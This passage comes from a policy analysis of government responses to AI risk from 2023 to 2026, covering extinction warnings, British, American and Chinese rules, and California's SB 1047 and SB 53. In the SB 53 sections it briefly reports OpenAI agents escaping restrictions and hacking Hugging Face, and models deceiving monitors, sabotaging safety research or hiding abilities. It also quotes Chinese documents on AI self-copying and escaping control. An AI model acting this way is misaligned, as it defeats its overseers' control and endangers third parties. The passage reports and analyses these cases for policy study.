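Some critics thought the warnings were alarmist and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the dispute, collects their objections that the people raising the alarm rarely explained how AI would cause extinction, relied on poor analogies with nuclear weapons, and "hijacked" a debate about bias and inequality. Cheung (2024) argued in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that regulators should not sidestep "messier and more mundane" damage to journalism, creative work and public debate.

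Those worried about extinction replied that people can worry about one danger without neglecting another, and that both kinds of harm have common causes, such as competitive pressure and weak accountability. They also complained that critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without arguing against it. Biden's order is some evidence against the claim that the warnings were a distraction, because it had whole sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. The Bletchley summit fits the claim better, because its agenda concentrated on frontier models and commentators complained that civil society had too few seats.

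Other critics suspected a business strategy. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which helps a company recruit staff and attract investment. Licensing could also shut out smaller rivals. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, asked why developers who thought their technology was so dangerous did not stop building it. This is a fair challenge to the executives who signed in May, but it applies much less to Hinton, who gave up his job, or to the many academics who signed.

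If OpenAI wanted licences as a barrier to competitors, it failed to get them. The outcome better fits a subtler suspicion, that companies gained goodwill by asking for strict rules that Congress was unlikely to pass, while accepting only voluntary ones. Sincere advocacy that failed would have produced the same testimony and commitments, so the two can't be told apart from the record. In either case, the companies could still have been right about the danger.

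### How Britain changed course

Britain offers the best evidence that the warnings changed policy, because its government had set out its position just before the warnings began to take effect. In a March 2023 white paper, the government called it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models. It told existing regulators to supervise the uses of AI and did not regulate development. The new taskforce was meant mainly to build national capability and encourage adoption, although ministers also spoke of safety.

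In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced the summit in June. He also refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed Hogarth to lead it, less than three months after Hogarth had signed the pause letter.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, studied this shift using policy analysis that emphasizes the role of ideas. Cheung attributes Britain's change of approach to a perceived crisis that people had framed as a threat to humanity, and treats the ability to set the agenda in this way as a distinct form of power. The timing supports this finding. ChatGPT was already famous when ministers published the white paper, so its launch alone cannot explain why they acted differently in June.

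The study's method is better at detecting the influence of ideas than at ruling out other explanations, and it covers only one country, so it has no comparison. Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and a summit on AI safety served that purpose whatever he believed about extinction. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), on AI crises, makes a similar point about framing and advises governments to prepare it in advance. But its case studies list framing as only one of four conditions for a crisis to produce effective governance. The others are a legitimate authority able to act, established channels for coordination, and aligned incentives. Sunak could create an institute and invite guests on his own authority, and companies had little reason to resist a summit that required almost nothing of them, whereas binding law would have met more resistance.

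The size of the shift is also open to dispute. *UK AI governance at a crossroads* describes a system that still relied on existing regulators and general principles, much as the white paper had proposed. The warnings changed what the taskforce worked on and gave Britain a diplomatic project, but they did not change British law.

### Who shaped the American order

Much of the US policy work was under way before the extinction statement. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the standards agency NIST released a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Harris and Jaikaran describe the executive order as building on both. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies in early May, weeks before the statement, and by 21 July the White House was openly drafting the order. The statement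 therefore cannot have started the process, though the pause letter and GPT-4 came early enough to have contributed.

The order's content went beyond the blueprint, which was mostly about discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. The order added reports on the largest training runs, tests for weapons capability and a definition of dangerous models that includes evading human control through deception. These additions address concerns of the people who had issued the warnings, and the demand to track large pools of computing power appears almost directly in the reporting duties.

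How those ideas entered the text is less clear. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* cites two *Politico* investigations from 2023, one into a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" in Washington and the other into the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak. The investigations are evidence that people worried about AI had access to officials, which doesn't establish that they wrote particular clauses. The companies had access too, and Altman's testimony mentions the meeting in May. Researchers were also publishing proposals for "frontier AI regulation" that summer, so drafters could have found the idea of a compute threshold without an adviser's help.

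### Three explanations

The extinction warnings of 2023 may not be enough to explain the policies that followed, because similar warnings had achieved little before. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson spoke of "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019. None of this led to a summit or a reporting duty. Year-end accounts still gave the 2023 warnings part of the credit, and TIME cited both rapid technical progress and "dire warnings" from AI's creators.

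That favours a second explanation, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused both the warnings and the policies. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* traces the controversies behind the first international initiatives on generative AI to ChatGPT's launch. If this explanation is right, a forecaster who treats the letter, the statement and the product launches as separate triggers is largely counting one event several times. The British white paper is evidence against it, because the government already knew about ChatGPT and had still decided to wait.

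A third possibility is that the product launches determined when governments acted, while the warnings determined what they did. This explanation fits the American order well but Britain less well, because without the warnings there might have been no summit in 2023. Britain aside, it is the best of the three explanations. If it is right, the warnings belong in the response function under $S_i$, the perceived size of a trigger, because they made officials see ChatGPT and GPT-4 as early signs of something dangerous when they might otherwise have seen only a popular product.

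A later petition suggests that the effect of such statements depends heavily on circumstances. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement has gathered over 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. In the months after its release, the US federal government was still removing rules on AI and adopted no comparable measures.

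## China's rules on generative AI, 2022 to 2026

In the summer of 2023, China adopted a requirement that developers get approval before releasing chatbots and other generative AI services to the public. The American and British governments declined to require approval for model releases that year. But China's approval tests mostly concern what a model writes about politics and other sensitive subjects, so China's speed is weak evidence of how fast a government reacts to catastrophic risk.

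### Two regulations that preceded ChatGPT

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which news, videos and products each user sees. Its March 2022 rules required platforms to be more open about these algorithms, let users control personalization and "actively transmit positive energy". In a 2025 study of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer judge the "positive energy" requirement too vague to enforce. They think the rules mattered more for creating a register of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI, and for giving officials practice in dealing with AI companies.

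The CAC then turned to "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar synthetic media. It required providers to label such content and check their users' real names. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's launch, but the CAC had published a draft a year earlier and issued the final text on 25 November 2022, five days before the launch. A forecaster who matches each new rule to the latest capability jump would wrongly count these rules as a very quick response to ChatGPT.

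### How the 2023 measures changed between April and July

ChatGPT prompted the next regulation, partly through Chinese products, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. Baidu released an invitation-only chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. On 11 April, the day Alibaba unveiled its model, the CAC published draft rules, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

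The comment period ended on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The CAC and six other agencies published the final measures, which included many of the scholars' changes, on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.

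| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
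| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Providers must stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no three-month deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must check real names | No such clause, though the deep synthesis rules still contain one |
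| Overuse | Providers must prevent excessive reliance by any user | The duty covers only minors |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or suspension | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension; no fines |

Most of these changes replaced a duty to guarantee a result with a duty to make an effort. A language model learns from billions of pages and sometimes invents facts, so no company could have promised that all its data and answers were true. The narrower scope probably mattered just as much. A Chinese company could train a model of any size and use it internally without coming under the measures, whereas Biden's order applied to the training of very large models even if they were never released.

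The CAC kept the draft's main political requirements. Both versions require output to uphold "core socialist values", ban content that incites people to overthrow the state, and hold the provider responsible for what its model generates. Both also require certain services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

### Filing and pre-release tests

The duty to file applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which include most public chatbots. The *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* for September and October (Cyberspace Administration of China [CAC], 2026) describes two procedures. A service with its own model files with the national CAC, while an app that only calls a filed model through a programming interface registers with the local office. The app must also show its users which model it runs on.

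TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which it drafted in October 2023 and finished in February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. It requires developers to make three checks before filing.

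- Training data: people review a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.
- Answers: the model answers at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- Refusals: the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, some of them about Chinese politics and history.

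A model can therefore pass while giving unacceptable answers to 100 questions out of 1,000. That tolerance is workable for offensive or politically awkward text, but it would make little sense in a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, where one correct answer could do great harm.

Companies completed 64 filings for generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Yicai (2026) reported in *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June* that the total had reached 988 by the end of June 2026. By 31 October, it was 1,245, and local offices had also registered 955 apps. Filings averaged about 20 a month in 2024 and more than 66 a month in September and October 2026.

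Sheehan and Singer interpret the acceleration in 2024 as a sign that the government was confident it could control what models write. The official counts leave out refusals and waiting times, so the acceleration might equally reflect more applicants. Either way, enforcement has not weakened in the three years since the interim measures took effect.

The measures are binding law, the fourth rung of the response ladder, but filing also lets officials delay a release, which is a fifth-rung power. Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August 2023, after it had received approval.

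### What the regulator was worried about

Zou and Zhang, a legal scholar and a journalism scholar, say the 2023 measures aim particularly at the safety and security of information content. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Singer writes that China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection, while California's newer law requires companies to plan for an AI system that exceeds human control or kills many people.

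The same concern may explain why the government was willing to relax the rules a little. Sheehan and Singer point out that if a chatbot produces a forbidden remark about Tiananmen, one user reads it, whereas a viral post can reach millions. On this view, officials eased off partly because they came to see chatbots as less of a political threat than social media, a reason unrelated to how capable the models were.

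The filing system could still matter for catastrophic risk later. Officials already examine each public service before release, so they could add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge by revising a technical standard, which would probably take far less time than passing a law. The tests would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Labels, and a general law that did not arrive

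In March 2025 regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Providers must attach a visible notice and embed a marker in the file's metadata, where software can find it. These requirements extended the labelling duty in the deep synthesis rules.

A general AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Sheehan and Singer attribute the delay to the wider push for development and say the government preferred to make small changes to its existing rules. An official at the state internet information centre counted about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). But China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, as Caixin noted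 in *China Will Accelerate Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

### Loss of control enters official documents

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traces Chinese regulators' discussion of loss of control to a safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework's drafters did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a third version warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

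In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. He also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and said the agency would push developers to report incidents and vulnerabilities. But much of his answer, which *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs* (Zhou Yifei, 2026) prints at length, was about making regulation easier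 on companies. He offered reasonable transition periods, lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules. At the same briefing he promoted wider use of AI in mining, manufacturing and transport.

Wang gave no date or draft, so his remarks are on the lowest rung of the ladder. Faster legislation is also not necessarily stricter, since companies may welcome one predictable law in place of dozens of separate rules.

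On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some people may take the essay for the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

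The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan asks for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, a list Chinese policymakers were already using in 2025. Qing Yuan also wants industry to keep reasonable room for experiments, and international cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay does not propose slowing development. It is good evidence that the perceived risk has risen within the Party, but this has not yet led to stronger kinds of measures.

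### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology that is already public.

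These controls belong in a separate category from the rules on generative AI. They would limit who can obtain Chinese technology abroad, but developers in China could still build and release the same systems at home. The ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, so safety may have played some part, but rivalry with the United States would explain the proposal just as well. Counting it as a response to AI risk would overstate the tightening of late 2026.

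### Does confidence explain the timing?

Sheehan and Singer argue that China's leaders relax control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and the economy is struggling, and reassert it when they feel strong. The study divides the record into four periods: little regulation from 2017, a crackdown from 2020, a looser phase after ChatGPT, and a "crossroads" from early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak.

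The crackdown fits well. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the CAC wrote its rules on algorithms and deepfakes. The softening of 2023 also fits, but with a delay. Growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, yet the CAC still published a very strict draft in April 2023. Sheehan and Singer explain that the regulator was following its established habits until scholars and companies objected. Those objections complement this explanation, since officials were more likely to listen when they needed growth. The NDRC was the second signatory of the final measures, after the CAC, which supports this.

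The evidence for the theory is weaker in 2025. Regulators adopted the labelling rules two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, as the theory would predict, but the CAC had published a draft in September 2024, when China still saw itself as catching up. The State Council dropped the general law from its plan in the same year that confidence returned. A weak economy could account for that, but the theory's two causes pull in opposite directions, so it can fit either outcome.

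Late 2026 is a better test, because the study came out in July 2025 and the theory could not have been fitted to later events. Chinese commentators had become more confident by then. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, cited the models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as proof that the gap with the United States was narrowing. Official language then became stricter, as the theory predicts. But anyone who thought China was reacting to dangerous models and incidents would have predicted the same change. At the 3 November briefing Wang mentioned several AI security incidents around the world that year, as Sina Finance (2026) reported in *AI Safety Challenges Require a Joint Response*. The theory also fits poorly with the 2024 framework, which described loss of control before DeepSeek had restored confidence. Confidence seems to be a better guide to how heavily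 China regulates than to which dangers its officials write about.

### A government without elections, watching the same models

China is a case for studying how policy reactions decay when no election replaces the government. The 2023 measures have stayed in force under the same leadership, while Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Yet the CAC weakened its draft within three months, and the State Council dropped the general law from its plan without any change of government. This suggests that $P(t)$, the receptivity of those in power in the response function, can fall for reasons other than an election.

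China is much less useful as a second test of what triggers a response, because its officials watch the same American models as everyone else. ChatGPT prompted the 2023 measures. *The World Urgently Needs to Improve AI Governance* (Zhang Xiaoru, 2026), a Xinhua survey, named both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Mythos as sources of new challenges. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. His warning concerned rivalry as much as AI, since he was describing a threat from foreign technology.

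China and the United States were both reacting to the release of ChatGPT, so a forecaster who counted their reactions as two independent observations would overstate the evidence. Comparing them can still show how different governments handle the same event. China issued binding rules, aimed mainly at speech, within nine months of the release, while the United States took eleven months to issue an executive order that covered weapons and loss of control.

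## California's frontier AI bills, from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing about such risks. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count the veto as a failed response to AI risk or as an early stage of a slow, weaker one.

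### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the operation thresholds from 2027.

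The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

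SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft before training it, and to be able to shut down the training and every copy under their control. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether they were following it. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and required an independent auditor to check compliance every year from 2026.

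The state's attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to stop. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

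### The arguments and the veto

Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety. Wiener argued that people tend to wait for a technology to do harm and then start "wringing our hands", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed SB 1047. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, which is unusual for a state bill.

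Much of the disagreement was about liability. Under a duty to take "reasonable care", a court decides after a disaster what the developer should have done. Supporters saw this as an advantage, because a company that cannot satisfy the law by completing a checklist has to think about what could go wrong. But the vague standard also means that a company can't calculate its potential liability in advance.

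In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

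Wiener complained that the veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. But Newsom conceded to the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's reasonable objection to the scope of SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which he later signed. Both bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations and leave out smaller models. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the audits and the liability for damages, so the burden on developers probably mattered more to the outcome than the veto message suggests.

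### From liability to transparency

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

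The group started from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. It cited as a warning the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It recommended that companies disclose their risk assessments and safety practices, that independent parties evaluate them, and that developers report serious incidents. It also advised lawmakers to focus on the risk AI adds beyond what older technologies, such as search engines, already pose.

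The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this approach. Rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed, so a law should first produce the evidence that later laws need. Cuéllar contributed to both reports, so the later one is a good guide to the designers' intentions but less useful as an independent assessment.

SB 53 was still stronger in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes that legislators had made to satisfy opponents. They

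- removed annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030,
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million,
- raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million,
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The clearest case is the audits, which legislators dropped even though the working group had recommended outside assessment. The change from liability to transparency therefore explains only part of the difference between the two bills.

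Anthropic supported SB 53. CalChamber, which had welcomed the veto, opposed the new bill unless legislators amended it further, and two other industry groups opposed it outright. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive fine-tuned versions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
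| Testing | Developers must test for critical harm before release and keep repeatable records | Developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk and follow their own method |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent and annual, from 2026 | None |
| Publication | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework, and a report with each new model, with redactions |
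| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents |
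| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not it causes harm |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law's most important requirement is probably that large developers comply with the safety frameworks they publish. These frameworks had been voluntary commitments, and SB 53 moved them up two rungs of the response ladder to binding law. But each company still decides what its own framework contains.

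### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it when Newsom signed SB 53. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, said that matching laws in two large states would be harder for the federal government to override.

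Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law remained stricter in some respects, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

By then the federal government was trying to block state AI laws, and the same industry was pressuring both governors. New York also had California's finished text to copy. A forecaster who counts the two laws as independent evidence of how states respond to AI would therefore be overconfident. The same applies to counting Illinois, which *Trust but Verify* lists as a third state with a similar framework.

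### The first year of SB 53

Under SB 53, companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office keeps both confidential and does not have to publish anonymized figures on incidents until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports it has received.

SB 53's definition of an incident soon proved narrow. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think this met the law's threshold for reporting. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can count without injury, but only if it demonstrates a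 materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 would more likely have covered the hack, because its definition included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The developer would still have had to accept that the event "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. The public learned of the hack anyway because OpenAI disclosed it, but the gap could have allowed a company with more to hide to stay silent.

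In August OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). This was a sharp change from its opposition to SB 1047, though its own incident had just made stricter rules more likely, which gave it a reason to want a say in them.

By February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had started building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the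 public (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

Public nuisance, a doctrine much older than SB 53, lets a state ask a court to stop conduct that harms the public. Officials who wanted to act quickly could use powers not designed for AI, as Italy did when it used data protection law against ChatGPT.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level and chose the rating as a precaution.

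The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating triggered a further requirement that OpenAI did not appear to have met before release. The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

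OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

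That acknowledgement is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because it makes the exemption depend on something the company could not measure well. The Midas Project had no direct measurement either, and leading a benchmark does not show that a model can work unsupervised for long periods. The legal question depends on how a court would read the framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

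Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had met the same requirement.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's apparent violation of SB 53 especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting one passage before the launch. A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less or word their promises more vaguely.

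### Failure, delay or partial success

A forecaster can code California's record in three ways. If the veto counts as a failure, the response has a strength of zero. If SB 53 counts as a delayed version of SB 1047, the response has full strength and a lag of 34 months, measured from ChatGPT's launch to the signing. If SB 53 counts as a partial success, the lag is the same but the strength is lower, and the forecaster needs some way of comparing the two bills to estimate it.

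A crude method is to count provisions. SB 1047 had ten main ones. SB 53 dropped six of them:

- the release ban,
- the shutdown requirement,
- audits,
- checks on customers of computing clusters,
- damages and court orders, and
- a state board to oversee the rules.

SB 53 kept four of SB 1047's ten provisions in narrower form: a published safety plan, risk assessment, incident reports and whistleblower protection. If SB 1047 scores 1 and each provision has equal weight, SB 53 scores 0.4 with full credit for those four provisions and 0.2 with half credit.

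In the response function, the strength of a response is proportional to $k$, the constant for how strongly a society reacts. For the same trigger and lag, coding the record as a delay therefore gives a $k$ 2.5 to 5 times as high as coding it as a partial success, and coding it as a failure gives a $k$ of zero. Weighting SB 1047's ten provisions equally is arbitrary. If the release ban made up half of the bill's strength and the other nine provisions shared the rest equally, SB 53 would score about 0.22 with full credit and 0.11 with half credit.

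Partial success is the best general description of California's effort to regulate frontier AI, because the SB 1047 veto led directly to the working group, and the working group's report to SB 53. But for estimating the chance that a government will be able to stop a dangerous release, it is more accurate to count the effort as a failure, because SB 53 gives the state no power to stop one.

The outcome recorded also depends on when the data ends. A dataset that closed in December 2024 would have recorded SB 1047 as a failure, but if extended by a year it would also have included SB 53, which became law. Forecasters would do better to treat a recently vetoed bill as a censored observation until its supporters have had a legislative session or two to try again.

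## DeepSeek R1 and the reaction of Western governments

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as capable as OpenAI's o1. No government is known to have adopted a rule in response to o1. Within a month of R1's release, Italy, Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and four American states had restricted its use, mainly because of concerns about China's access to data.

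### What R1 could do and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which it had released in December 2024. It trained the model on problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. R1 was somewhat behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and far behind on factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). Anyone could download R1's weights and modify or resell the model, although DeepSeek did not release the training data.

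The press put the cost at about $6 million. This figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3's final training run, which used 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated. A later version of the R1 paper adds $294,000 for turning V3 into R1.

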